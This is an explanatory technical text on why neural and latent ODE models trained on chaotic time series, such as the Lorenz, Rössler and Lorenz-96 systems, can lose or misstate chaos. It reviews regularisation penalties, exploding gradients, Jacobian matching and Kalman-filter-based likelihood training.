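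This construction follows from the mathematics and is not a published result about latent ODE models. It proves that the penalty doesn't rule out chaos, but not that training would find this solution. A very steep decoder may be hard to train, and it also enlarges every error in the hidden state. Suppose the motion is 30 times smaller, as in the predator–prey test, while the encoder and solver errors stay the same size. Those errors are then 30 times larger relative to the motion. According to the formula for the forecast horizon, this shortens the horizon by ln 30, or about 3.4 Lyapunov times, which is 3.8 time units in the Lorenz system. The penalty could therefore shorten useful forecasts of a chaotic system even if the learned model had exactly the right exponent.

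### A fixed starting state and a slow clock

The second premise, that hidden trajectories must separate exponentially, holds in the long run. A decoder with a limited slope can enlarge a hidden gap only by a limited factor, so it cannot produce exponential growth forever from hidden states that stay equally close. But the premise need not hold over the finite time that a forecast covers.

The hidden state could hold a fixed record of the starting state and one variable that increases slowly, like a clock. The decoder would then calculate the forecast from the starting state and the elapsed time. Two hidden trajectories would always stay the same distance apart, so the hidden motion would not be chaotic, and the decoder would have to produce all the separation between forecasts. For the Lorenz system, the decoder's sensitivity to the starting state would have to grow about 8,000-fold over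 ten time units, since exp(0.9 × 10) ≈ 8,100. A real network would probably fail well before that. If it cannot distinguish starting states finely enough, it minimizes squared error by returning the average over all those that look alike, which is the fading forecast of the doubling-map example.

Sampson and Melchior expect something like this clock: they write that time probably occupies only a low-dimensional part of the hidden space, while the rest describes the system's parameters and starting state. This suits a repeating cycle, because a few constants fix the cycle and a single variable gives the position along it, but a chaotic trajectory has no such short description.

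The penalty does not obviously favour the clock over a shrunken chaotic motion. If the decoder can stretch distances by a factor of at most K, the hidden path must be at least 1/K times as long as the observed path in both cases. The scaling by C probably favours the clock, because a fixed record of the starting state differs between recordings and so supplies the spread that makes S small. A hidden state that follows the chaotic motion passes through much the same region in every recording of the same system, so it varies as much over time as between recordings, unless the encoder adds labels that don't help the forecast. This gives some reason to expect the penalty to discourage chaotic hidden motion, though more because of the scaling than the short path, and the strength of the effect is unknown.

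### Evidence from chaotic data

No published work appears to test the path-length penalty on a known chaotic system. The abstract of the 2025 journal version of Sampson and Melchior's paper names the same three test systems. Wiemann and Melchior (2025), in *Optimization as a Dynamical System*, later applied the penalty to records of neural network training. Their latent ODE model followed the training error, the accuracy and the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), and it could predict most of a training run closely from the first 5%. They also ran ensembles of 30 forecasts from slightly different hidden starting states, but used them to choose learning rates, not as error bars. Training curves can be jagged, partly because training involves random choices, and these experiments don't establish whether the underlying process is chaotic or whether the model has the right exponent.

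Models without the penalty offer indirect evidence. For example, *Latent Twins* (2025) describes a model that jumps directly from one time to another through a hidden space, which is close to the clock arrangement. The paper reports that on the Lorenz system, the model captured only coarse trends when its training pairs were arbitrarily far apart in time. This fits the argument about the decoder, but the network had only 267 adjustable parameters, and a larger one might have done better.

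*Physiome-ODE* (2025) includes a test on 200 irregularly sampled Lorenz recordings. Each model received the first five-sixths of a recording and forecast the rest. The squared error was 1.334 for GRU-ODE, a learned ODE model, and 1.303 for a baseline that forecasts a constant. No model was significantly better than this baseline.

Far past the horizon, a forecast with full-sized swings would have about twice the constant's error, or 2.6, and GRU-ODE's error was about half that. If its forecasts contained little information about the true trajectory, their swings must have been much too small. This inference from the scores suggests that a learned ODE model can give an overly smooth forecast of chaos even without a penalty on its path.

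Learned models do not always produce regular motion. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes a transformer that generated chaotic Lorenz motion at parameters where its training data contained none. The generated motion had a largest Lyapunov exponent of 1.04, against 0.90 for the real system. This is a counterexample to a general tendency toward regular motion, but not to the narrower claim about short latent paths, because the transformer was not a learned ODE model and received the parameters as an input.

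A fairly simple direct test would be to train the same latent ODE model on Lorenz data with several values of the weight w, including zero, and calculate the largest Lyapunov exponent of each trained model. If the exponent fell steadily as w rose while the training error stayed low, the penalty would be hiding chaos in the way the warning suggests.

### Penalties on speed, acceleration and the Jacobian

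The path-length penalty had relatives that served a different purpose. Finlay and colleagues wanted to speed up the training of neural ODEs that generate images. These models move random points until their distribution matches the data, and only the final positions matter. Twisted paths force the solver to take many small steps, so Finlay and colleagues added two penalties. The first is kinetic energy, the squared speed added up over time:

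∫ |f(z)|² dt

Path length is the same whether a point moves steadily or waits and then moves faster. Kinetic energy, summed over the whole time interval, is lowest for steady motion. It doubles if the point waits for half the interval and then covers the same distance at a steady speed in the other half. When the model is free to choose any route, penalising kinetic energy therefore favours straight lines at constant speed. Straight routes do no harm in an image generator, but a forecasting model needs to match the data throughout the trajectory.

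Like the path-length penalty, the kinetic penalty can become small without removing chaos. Shrinking the Lorenz motion a thousandfold reduces its kinetic energy a millionfold but doesn't change its Lyapunov exponent. Finlay and colleagues also noted that the penalty acts only on trajectories in the training data, so the motion may still be irregular elsewhere. They therefore also penalized the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J. With both penalties, training on a standard set of small images took 31.8 hours instead of 91.3, with almost the same quality.

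This second penalty is more dangerous for a chaotic system. The largest Lyapunov exponent cannot exceed the average norm of the Jacobian along a trajectory, and that average cannot exceed the square root of the average sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. If training drove this average sum below 0.81, the exponent would be below 0.9, and the model could not reproduce the Lorenz system's chaos. The model can't lower this penalty by shrinking the hidden motion, because that leaves the Jacobian unchanged.

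Newer penalties differ in how directly they limit separation. *ODE-GS* (2025), a latent ODE method for predicting moving three-dimensional scenes, penalises the acceleration of the hidden state. When f doesn't depend on time, this acceleration equals the Jacobian times the velocity. The penalty therefore limits stretching only along the direction of travel, while the exponential growth in chaotic motion occurs in other directions. The method increases the penalty's weight during training because a strong early penalty can prevent the model from learning the motion.

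At the other extreme, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, penalise the finite-time Lyapunov exponents directly. Their models sort points into two classes, and the penalty is meant to keep tiny changes in the input from changing the predicted class. This is sensible for a classifier, but in a model that forecasts a chaotic system, the same penalty would remove the sensitivity that the model has to reproduce.

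Forecasters still have good reason to penalise the Jacobian, because doing so can stop a model's errors from blowing up. Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, trained an ODE model on two-step pieces of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of a flame front. Over 640 steps, its error reached 4.77 × 10¹⁴. A failure that large is obvious, but if a penalty prevents it by making the model too insensitive, the forecast will still be wrong, and the error will be much harder to notice.

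Janvier and Meunier tested a penalty on the size of the Jacobian on the same equation. It stabilised the forecasts, though other methods did better, and it gave the worst results of any method on a rotating rigid body, which is not chaotic. They measured trajectory error and how well the model preserved quantities that should stay constant, so we can't tell from their results whether the stabilised model had the right Lyapunov exponents. They also argue that forcing L below 1, which makes trajectories converge, suits systems that settle to a steady state but not chaotic ones. Their bound allows a compromise, but they found it hard to choose the right penalty strength when they could check it only on short forecasts.

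Nie and Suzuki (2026), in *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability*, let the strength vary from place to place. They work with fluid models that map one state to the next, and they report that a uniform limit on the Jacobian smears out sharp fronts, as if the fluid were too viscous. At each place, their penalty is

½ · exp(−s) · |J|² + ½ · s

where a small extra network chooses the tolerance s. The best choice is s = ln |J|², which leaves a cost of ½ + ln |J|. Doubling the Jacobian then adds only 0.69 to the cost, however large it already is, whereas a fixed penalty on |J|² would quadruple. This should leave more room for strong local stretching. Nie and Suzuki tested it on a one-dimensional equation that forms steep fronts and on flow past a cylinder, where it kept long forecasts stable. The penalty still pulls every Jacobian towards zero, though, and a chaotic system needs one of a particular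 size. Janvier and colleagues instead penalise the difference between the learned Jacobian and the true one, or an estimate of it from the data.

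## Why fitting chaotic data can give the wrong dynamics

A learned ODE model can get a chaotic system wrong even without a penalty on its path or its Jacobian. Training adjusts the network's weights using the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes with a small change in each weight. On chaotic data, the gradient tends to grow exponentially with the length of the training window, the time over which the model has to match the data. Forecasters therefore often train on short windows, which only weakly constrain the model's long-run behaviour.

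### Gradients through an ODE solver

Suppose that the loss J depends on the model's state at the end of a window of length T. Changing a weight θ slightly changes f at every moment in the window. Each change pushes the state a little off course, and the push then grows or shrinks until time T. If a(t) is the sensitivity of J to a push at time t, the gradient adds up all these effects:

dJ/dθ = ∫ a(t) · ∂f/∂θ dt, from 0 to T

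The adjoint method finds a(t) by working backwards from its value at time T. The solution is

a(t) = a(T) · Φ(T, t)

where the matrix Φ(T, t) turns a small push at time t into its effect at time T. The greatest factor by which this matrix can lengthen a push is exp(λ_FT · (T − t)), where λ_FT is the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent over that stretch. If the model's motion is chaotic, a(t) therefore grows exponentially from the end of the window back to its start.

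Čukarska, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Random-Feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems*, turn this into a theorem about the weights. (Koopman generators describe a nonlinear system through linear equations for functions of its state.) In its simplified form, the theorem covers a learned ODE model that the adjoint method trains on chaotic data. As T increases, the gradient grows at least as fast as a constant times

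exp((λ − ε) · T)

for any ε > 0, however small, where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent.

The proof holds for a(t), unless the sensitivity at the end of the window is at right angles to the direction of greatest stretching. The step from a(t) to the weights has a gap, because it assumes only an upper bound on how strongly the weights affect f. A lower bound on the gradient would also need a lower bound on that effect, and effects from different moments can cancel. The gradient is therefore likely to grow exponentially, but the theorem doesn't prove that it always does. In the team's test on Lorenz data, the gradient did grow exponentially with the length of the window, and the trained model could not forecast the system.

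For the Lorenz system, with λ = 0.9, the average growth factor exp(0.9T) is as follows.

| Window (time units) | Steps of 0.01 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 500 | 90 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 8,100 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 66 million |

In a window of 10 time units, a push at the start affects the final state about 8,100 times as much as the same push at the end. The gradient therefore depends almost entirely on f early in the window, and an ordinary weight adjustment greatly changes the end of the trajectory.

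A more accurate solver doesn't help, because the growth comes from the equation itself. Chen and colleagues' version of the adjoint method adds another problem, because it recomputes the trajectory backwards in time, which turns contraction into growth. The Lorenz system contracts at a rate of about 14.5 in one direction, so a small error in the backward calculation grows about two-million-fold in one time unit. *A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (Li, Harlim and colleagues, 2025) notes that this backward step is often unstable. For short windows, it calculates gradients directly through the steps of the forward solution. This removes the error from running time backwards, but the growth in the table remains.

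During training, the model's own largest exponent determines whether gradients grow or shrink, because Φ depends on the Jacobian of the learned f. If a network starts out regular, its gradients may not explode until it begins to resemble the real system. If the model's trajectories converge, a(t) shrinks. With a largest exponent of −1, a small change to the state 10 time units before the end of the window shrinks to about 0.005% of its size by the end. Training therefore runs more smoothly when the model is regular than when it is chaotic. This might push the model towards regular motion, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

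### Many valleys in the loss

On chaotic data with a long window, large gradients usually point towards a nearby local minimum instead of the best fit, which makes their size more of a problem.

The doubling map shows why. Suppose training has to find the starting value from the later signal, as the encoder of a latent ODE model does. For a guess g, the predicted signal after n steps is cos(2π 2ⁿ g). At step 10, the prediction goes through 1,024 full cycles as g moves from 0 to 1, so 2,048 guesses match a typical observed value exactly. The loss at that step has a minimum at each of these guesses, and neighbouring minima are on average less than 0.0005 apart.

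Including the earlier steps in the loss rules out nearly all the wrong guesses, but the loss surface stays rough because the signal at step 10 is up to 128 times as steep as at step 3. Each extra step doubles the number of local minima. Gradient descent usually ends in the minimum nearest to the first guess, so it finds the right one only if that guess is already accurate to about three decimal places. With a window of three steps, an error of two or three hundredths would usually be harmless.

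Fitting the weights of a learned ODE model is difficult for a similar reason, since the effect of changing a weight also grows exponentially along the trajectory. If the data are noisy or incomplete, training on long windows also favors averaged forecasts.

Short windows avoid these problems, but they contain little information about how errors grow. Li and colleagues trained their standard model on windows of 25 points, which on Lorenz data cover 0.24 time units. In that time, a small error grows by about 24% on average. In a model with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.9, it would grow by 7%. A difference that small can easily go unnoticed in the training loss, although it would be obvious over 10 time units.

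### An accurate f with the wrong attractor

In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy shortened the training window to a single step. They simulated the Lorenz system at its usual settings, recorded the state every 0.01 time units, and trained an ODE model on 10,000 noise-free points to predict each next state from the current one. On 8,000 further points, the learned f differed from the true one by less than 5% on average.

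This is a good fit by the usual standards of machine learning. But a fully connected network run forward from a random starting point produced an atypical orbit, meaning a trajectory unlike those that almost all starting points produce in the real system.

They then added a second term to the loss:

loss = |F̂(x) − F(x)|² + w · |DF̂(x) − DF(x)|²

F is the true map from one state to the next, F̂ is the learned one, and DF and DF̂ are their Jacobians. The weight w was 500 for the Lorenz system. This method, Jacobian matching, requires the true Jacobian at every training point.

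The table compares the two losses for three kinds of network over runs of 50,000 steps. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the states visited by the model would have to move for their distribution to match the true one. The last column combines the errors in all three Lyapunov exponents.

| Network | Loss | Wasserstein distance | Error in average state | Error in exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
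| Fully connected | Squared error | 18.97 | 15.22 | 9.70 |
| Fully connected | With Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.012 |
| Residual | Squared error | 1.36 | 0.78 | 10.85 |
| Residual | With Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.011 |
| Fourier | Squared error | 10.54 | 9.43 | 22.16 |
| Fourier | With Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.97 | 0.051 |

An error of 15.22 in the average state is very large, since a model that stayed at the centre of one lobe forever would be off by only about 12.5. The residual network, which has shortcut connections between its layers, did far better with squared error alone, so the network's design also matters.

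Some of the improvement may come from a better fit to f itself. In the search for the best settings, the fully connected network's lowest average error in f was 1.03% with squared error and 0.10% with Jacobian matching. The residual network's lowest error fell less, from 1.31% to 0.69%, but its error in the exponents still fell about a thousandfold. Matching the derivative therefore seems to be the main cause of the improvement.

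### Chaos with the wrong contraction

The fully connected network remained chaotic. Its Lyapunov exponents were 0.87, 0.01 and −4.82, compared with true values of 0.9, 0 and −14.52. The positive exponent was about right, and almost all the error was in the negative one. The sum of the three exponents is the exponential rate at which a small blob of states changes volume. During one circuit of a lobe, a blob would shrink to about 6% of its original volume in the learned model, compared with 0.007% in the real system.

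An ensemble from this model would probably spread at nearly the right rate, so its forecasts would not be overconfident in the way Sampson and Melchior describe. They would still be wrong, because the model's trajectories visit the wrong states. A forecaster who checked only the largest Lyapunov exponent would miss this error.

On other systems, the largest exponent was wrong as well.

| System | True | Squared error | With Jacobian |
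|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Rössler (three variables) | 0.0665 | 0.0008 | 0.0609 |
| Hyperchaotic (four variables) | 4.00 | 4.14 | 4.38 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (127 variables) | 0.304 | 0.165 | 0.290 |
| Plucked tent map | 0.320 | 0.582 | 0.501 |

The Rössler result comes closest to the original warning. The real system has a Lyapunov time of 15 time units, but the model trained with squared error has a Lyapunov time of 1,250, so an ensemble of its forecasts would stay bunched long after the real system had become unpredictable. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a chaotic flame front, the model's largest Lyapunov exponent was about half the true value, although the model also had too many positive exponents. On the plucked tent map, a one-dimensional zigzag, the model was too chaotic. Training with squared error on single steps therefore does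 not consistently remove chaos.

Park and colleagues also trained a latent model with random noise in its hidden equation, using a likelihood instead of squared error. The model generated states distributed much like those of the Lorenz system. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.84 with the noise on, but −0.44 when they solved only the deterministic part of the hidden equation. Without the noise, the model would settle down, so the noise seems to have kept its motion irregular. A realistic-looking attractor is therefore weak evidence that a latent model has learned chaotic dynamics.

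Longer windows helped up to a point. Training the fully connected network to match 50 steps instead of one reduced the Wasserstein distance from 18.97 to 1.42. The network's negative exponent improved from −5.53 with 10 steps to −9.87 with 40, then levelled off, while the positive exponent drifted up to 0.96. Some starting states still led to atypical orbits, and small changes in the window length could make training unstable. Part of the benefit probably arises because the Jacobian multiplies an error at one step as it passes to the next, so a loss over several steps depends indirectly on the Jacobian.

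### Shadowing and the derivative

An exact trajectory can stay close to a computed one, which is called shadowing. Shadowing can also apply to a learned trajectory, even though the learned trajectory departs slightly from the true dynamics at every step. Errors in contracting directions die out by themselves, and a tiny correction to the starting state can make up for later errors in stretching directions, because the correction's effect grows. A system is uniformly hyperbolic if the directions at every point on its attractor split cleanly and uniformly into these two kinds. For such systems, Park and colleagues prove that true trajectories shadow those of a learned model if both the learned map and its Jacobian stay close to the true ones along the way. The Lorenz system is not exactly uniformly hyperbolic, so the theorem is only a guide for it.

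An accurate function can have a badly wrong derivative. Adding the earlier example, 0.001 · sin(1000z), to the correct f introduces a squared error of at most one millionth but changes the slope by up to 1. Lyapunov exponents depend on the Jacobian along the trajectory, so a model trained only on values can have the wrong exponents.

The derivative also affects how the model behaves just off the training data. The Lorenz attractor is extremely thin, so the training points lie almost on a surface. Squared error at those points hardly constrains how strongly the model pulls nearby states back to the surface. If the pull is too weak, the model can drift into regions where it has no data. This drift may matter more than the theorem's condition on the Jacobian, because the classical shadowing lemma for hyperbolic systems requires only that each step be accurate near the attractor. However, adding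 training data from outside the attractor did not give the model the right statistics, so a lack of such data can't be the whole explanation.

Even perfect shadowing doesn't guarantee the right long-run statistics. In the doubling map, the trajectory that starts at 1/3 alternates forever between 1/3 and 2/3, while trajectories from almost all other starting values eventually cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly. If a learned model alternated between 1/3 and 2/3, a true trajectory would shadow it perfectly, but the model's long-run statistics would be wrong for almost all starting values.

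Park and colleagues therefore have to assume that the shadowing trajectories are typical. The plucked tent map is a known case where they may not be. For that map, Jacobian matching gave an exponent of 0.501 instead of 0.320, although the learned map looked reasonably accurate.

### Learning from neighbouring points

Jacobian matching in this form is of little use for a system with unknown equations, because the true Jacobian is unavailable. *Watch your neighbors* (Ko, Giraldo and Lee, 2026) replaces it with information from the data. When a trajectory passes close to a point that it or another trajectory visited earlier, the change in the gap between the two paths afterwards shows how the system stretches and contracts there.

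For each data point, the method picks neighbours from a ring around it. The inner radius is eight times the estimated standard deviation of the noise. The noise in the difference between two points is typically 1.4 standard deviations in each variable, so it is less than a fifth of the distance between them. The outer radius is large enough for the average ring to contain 5% of all the points, because the model tends to overfit with fewer neighbours.

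The recorded data show where the neighbours went next. For the model's version, the method solves an equation for the gap g between the central point and each neighbour:

dg/dt = J · g + a second-order correction

J is the Jacobian of the learned f. The correction is needed because the gaps aren't infinitely small. Training then compares the distributions of real and predicted points using the maximum mean discrepancy. With a suitable formula for similarity between points, this discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The full loss adds it to the squared error over ten steps.

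Ko and colleagues tested the neighbourhood method on the Lorenz system and on chaotic systems with four and six variables. Each training set had 50 trajectories of 1,000 points, with noise of 1%, 5% or 10%. They compared the method with ordinary training and with DySLIM, which penalises differences between the model's long-run distribution and that of the data. The neighbourhood method gave the most accurate Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents, including the negative exponents, where ordinary training had its largest errors. DySLIM matched the long-run distribution slightly better. At 10% noise, the other two methods got f wrong near the origin of the Lorenz system, where a trajectory turns towards one lobe or the other.

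With only 1% noise, ordinary training also learned the attractors well, whereas the single-step experiments produced atypical orbits even with noise-free data. The ten-step windows and the larger, rescaled training set may explain the difference. The result suggests that squared error often works if the windows are somewhat longer and the data are good.

The researchers chose the method's settings, such as the number of neighbours and the weight of the new term, using noise-free validation data. They did the same for DySLIM, so the comparison seems fair, but someone with real measurements would not have such data and might get worse results. The method also needs measurements of every variable, so it cannot be used for many of the problems that people apply latent ODE models to.

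### Filtering noise without a solver

Li and colleagues deal with noise by using the weak form of the equation, which avoids solving it. If the true trajectory u satisfies du/dt = f(u), one can multiply both sides by a smooth function φ that is zero at both ends of an interval and integrate. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from u to φ:

∫ [u · φ′ + f(u) · φ] dt = 0

A computer can evaluate this directly from the measurements, without estimating du/dt from noisy data or running the model forward. Because the model isn't run forward, the gradients of this part of the loss don't grow with the length of the interval.

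For the Lorenz system, they used 10,000 points and intervals of 50 steps, or 0.5 time units, with a new interval centred on every second point. The function was φ = (1 − s²)⁸, where s runs from −1 to 1 across the interval. On each interval, the method in effect compares a weighted average of f with a weighted average of the measured rate of change. With these settings, the noise in that average rate is about 2.6 times the noise in one measurement. Subtracting neighbouring measurements and dividing by the time step of 0.01 would make it about 141 times.

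The full loss is the squared error over a single step plus 0.5 times this weak form. The standard model in the comparison needed windows of 25 points. Li and colleagues report that their version gave accurate short-term forecasts and long-run behaviour on the Lorenz system, on larger chaotic systems and on real atmospheric data.

The weak form addresses noise and exploding gradients, but it does not directly address errors in the derivative of f. It evaluates f only at the measured states, and a ripple like the one in the sine example would nearly vanish in the average. A model trained this way could therefore still contract too slowly towards its attractor. The neighbourhood method constrains the Jacobian, but it still has to run the model through a solver, so its windows must stay short.

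## How predicted error bars lose touch with chaos

A forecaster who worries about overconfidence might train a model to predict its own uncertainty and score it with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which heavily penalises error bars that are too narrow. But Herz and colleagues found that, on noisy chaotic data, some versions of this training removed the chaos from the model altogether.

They describe three failures. In core collapse, training makes the model stretch small errors less, because this narrows the predicted spread. In noise masking, training raises the model's noise level to account for its errors and leaves the dynamics wrong. In blind uncertainty, the error bars don't reflect where the system is unstable, although the model's dynamics may be good.

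### How a model carries its spread forward

Each model has a deterministic core F, which maps the state at one time step to the state at the next. Random noise is added at every step, and more noise is added to each measurement. A covariance matrix P describes the spread of possible states in every direction. To move P forward by one step, the standard formula treats F as linear near the forecast:

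P(next) = J P Jᵀ + Γ

J is the Jacobian of F, and Γ is the covariance of the noise at each step. With a single variable, P is the variance and J is the slope of F, so a slope of 2 doubles the standard deviation. If the forecaster measures every variable, the predicted measurement has covariance Ω = P + Λ, where Λ is the covariance of the measurement noise.

The predicted error bars and the Lyapunov exponents depend on the same Jacobians, so any training that changes the Jacobians to improve the error bars also changes how chaotic the model is.

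### Why the likelihood penalises stretching

With several variables, the NLL of a bell-shaped forecast with mean μ becomes

NLL = ½ ln det Ω + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Ω⁻¹ (x − μ) + constant

where x is the observation. The determinant, det Ω, measures how large a region the forecast covers and replaces the single width s in the earlier formula.

Consider an open-loop forecast, which runs forward with no correction from new observations. With one variable, a constant slope J greater than 1 and a starting variance V, the predicted variance after h steps is

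Ω = J²ʰ V + (1 + J² + … + J²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾) Γ + Λ

For large h, the variance grows like J²ʰ. The largest Lyapunov exponent λ of this map is ln J, so

½ ln Ω ≈ hλ + constant

The first term of the NLL therefore grows by λ with each forecast step. Reducing λ from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers this term by 2.5 at step 25.

For several variables, Herz and colleagues multiply every Jacobian by eˢ and see what happens as s changes. They group the contributions to the spread by the number ℓ of Jacobians that each has passed through:

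Ω(s) = Λ + A₀ + e²ˢ A₁ + e⁴ˢ A₂ + … + e²ʰˢ Aₕ

The derivative of the log-determinant term is then

d/ds (½ ln det Ω) = Σ ℓ · e²ˡˢ · tr(Ω⁻¹ Aₗ), summed over ℓ from 1 to h

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. None of these terms is negative, so shrinking the Jacobians always lowers the cost if any of the spread has passed through one. The factor ℓ gives extra weight to the oldest errors, which the model has stretched most often.

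In the Lorenz system, the log-determinant grows roughly with the sum of the positive exponents, even though a small blob of states shrinks in volume. This is because noise keeps the spread in the contracting directions above a minimum, while the spread in the stretching direction keeps growing.

The second term of the NLL can counteract this pressure, because it worsens the score when real errors exceed the predicted spread. Herz and colleagues also point out that likelihood is not biased in itself. If the model could represent the true dynamics and training used the exact probabilities, the true dynamics would have the best expected score. The problem is the linear formula, in which the spread grows exponentially without limit, while real errors stop growing when they reach the size of the attractor. Once the predicted spread is far larger than the real errors, the second term is almost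 zero, and the model can improve its score by stretching nearby trajectories apart less.

### A noisy tent map

The tent map is simple enough to put numbers on this. It takes a value z between 0 and 1 to

f(z) = s · min(z, 1 − z)

Herz and colleagues simulated 50,000 trajectories of 25 steps with a slope of s = 1.8. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 at each step and measurement noise of 0.02, then found the slope with the highest likelihood.

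No distribution between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5. Yet for a forecast that starts from one measurement, the linear formula with the true slope gives a standard deviation of 0.05 after one step, 0.63 after five, 11.9 after ten and about 80,000 after 25. With a slope of 1.2, it gives only 0.39 after ten steps. If the typical error at step ten is 0.3, the NLL there (leaving out the constant) is 2.48 for the true slope and −0.65 for the wrong one. Lower is better, so the wrong slope scores better.

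The early steps pull the fitted slope toward the true one, because a slope of 1.2 can miss by 0.3 one step ahead, about six times its predicted spread. The best slope over the whole window is a compromise, and in the open-loop calculation it was below 1.8. This weakens the chaos but may not remove it, because the tent map stays chaotic as long as its slope is above 1.

### Scoring one observation at a time

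The remedy is to keep the predicted spread small enough for the linear formula to work. Herz and colleagues do this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a forecast with noisy measurements, and call their version KAFFEE. The filter runs the core forward by one step and calculates the predicted variance P. Training scores the next observation against this forecast. The filter then uses the observation to correct the state, and the next step starts from the corrected state. With one variable, the correction is

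K = P / (P + Λ)

corrected state = forecast + K · (observation − forecast)

corrected variance = (1 − K) · P

If the forecast is much less certain than the measurement, K is close to 1 and the corrected state is close to the measurement. For the tent map, K settles at about 0.87, and the predicted standard deviation before each observation stays near 0.05. The true slope did best under this scoring.

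The filter also deals with a simpler bias that arises when training treats noisy measurements as exact states. In a linear system with slope a, the best one-step prediction from noisy data has the slope

a · (variance of the state) / (variance of the state + variance of the noise)

If the noise variance is a tenth of the state variance, a true slope of 1.05 is estimated as 0.95, so growing errors appear to shrink. Herz and colleagues calculated the same effect for the logistic map, another one-variable chaotic system. As they increased the noise, the best-fitting map went from chaos to repeating cycles and then to a fixed point. This bias can affect any model trained on one-step predictions from noisy data, whether or not it has error bars.

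### Five kinds of training on Lorenz-96

The noisy 20-variable system mentioned earlier is Lorenz-96, a simplified atmosphere with its variables arranged in a circle. The data had noise in both the motion and the measurements. Herz and colleagues first trained 20 recurrent networks without error bars, then trained each one further in five different ways, so every comparison starts from the same 20 networks. In one, they froze the core and fitted only the noise levels. In the other four, they also changed the core, pairing either open-loop forecasts or the Kalman filter with either the Jacobian formula for the spread or a simpler rule that adds the same amount at every step.

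The table gives median results. The expansion rate is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. The last column is the correlation between how fast the predicted spread grows at each moment and how fast the true Jacobian would make it grow.

| Training | Spread uses Jacobian | CRPS (lower is better) | Error in expansion rate | Match with true instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core frozen | Yes | 0.545 | 2.77 | 0.28 |
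| Open-loop | Yes | 0.956 | 4.87 | 0.32 |
| Open-loop | No | 1.527 | 4.87 | 0 |
| Kalman filter (KAFFEE) | Yes | 0.551 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Kalman filter | No | 0.569 | 0.40 | 0 |

An error of 4.87 means that the core no longer stretches errors in any direction, so both kinds of open-loop training typically removed the chaos completely. The original networks had an error of 2.77, which KAFFEE reduced to 0.81. The filter without the Jacobian had an even lower error, but by design its error bars could not reflect the stretching, which is why the last column shows 0.

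The last column does not measure the overall rate of growth. The open-loop models that used the Jacobian were no longer chaotic, yet they scored 0.32, slightly more than the frozen ones. When Herz and colleagues compared growth over longer forecasts, this match fell towards zero.

The collapsed models were also worse at short forecasts. For forecasts spanning a quarter of a Lyapunov time, the NLL on new data was 1.39 for KAFFEE and 1.43 for the frozen core, but 1.90 for open-loop training with the Jacobian and 2.15 without it. A forecaster who tested the collapsed models on new data would probably have noticed a problem.

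In a more worrying comparison, Herz and colleagues replaced the filter's calculated correction with a fixed one that always moved the state a quarter of the way to the measurement. The NLL was 1.394, almost the same as KAFFEE's 1.388, but the error in the expansion rate was 2.83 instead of 0.81. Models with nearly equal likelihoods can therefore differ greatly in how chaotic they are.

Noise can also hide the fact that a model's core has stopped being chaotic. Late in open-loop training with the Jacobian, long runs with the noise switched on came to look more like the real system, even though the core was no longer chaotic. Similarly, Park and colleagues' latent model was chaotic only with its noise on.

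### Other reasons for the collapse

The log-determinant cannot explain every collapse in the table. Networks whose spread doesn't use the Jacobian also lost their chaos, even though changing their core has no effect on the log-determinant. In these networks, the core affects the likelihood only through the mean forecast, so training it amounts to minimising a weighted squared error. As in the doubling-map example, squared error rewards forecasts that fade towards the average. The scored part of each window lasted about two Lyapunov times, long enough for a small error to grow about sevenfold, so the reward for fading may already have been substantial.

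The same group also showed noise masking, with a learned measurement noise of 0.29, compared with 0.10 for KAFFEE. Such a model may have error bars wide enough on average, but it treats instability as randomness. A forecaster who trusted it would see little reason to buy a better sensor, even though a more accurate starting state would extend the forecast.

The tent map isolates the log-determinant effect because its noise levels are fixed and only the slope varies. On Lorenz-96, the effect probably contributed to the collapse of the open-loop models that used the Jacobian, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the reward for averaging.

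The filter's success also has more than one cause. Each correction pulls the state towards the data, which reduces the influence of earlier states on later ones. For many of the networks in these tests, when all variables are measured, each step multiplies a small change by (I − K)J instead of J. In the tent map, this lowers the factor from 1.8 to about 0.23, so gradients are much less likely to explode. Herz and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the same filter but leaving the corrections out of the gradient calculation. The error in the expansion rate rose from 0.81 to 4.13, so scoring one step at a time was not enough by itself.

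### When it is better to leave the core alone

The results on the three-variable Lorenz system were less favourable to KAFFEE. The original networks already reproduced the expansion rate of about 0.9 well, with an error of 0.040. Further training with KAFFEE raised that error to 0.074 and made the attractor less accurate. Freezing the core and fitting only the noise gave a better NLL than KAFFEE (1.77 against 1.93), and its match with the true instability was 0.74, close to KAFFEE's 0.78. Open-loop training again made most of the networks lose their chaos. In one example, the version with the Jacobian ended at a fixed point and the version without it ended in a repeating cycle.

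It therefore seems sensible to fit the noise around a frozen core first, and to change the core only if its dynamics are poor. The dynamics are hard to judge on real data because nobody knows the true expansion rate. Herz and colleagues also tried their methods on five recordings of electrical brain activity. KAFFEE gave a better likelihood than the frozen core on all five, but they acknowledge that a better fit there cannot show that the model has the right dynamics.

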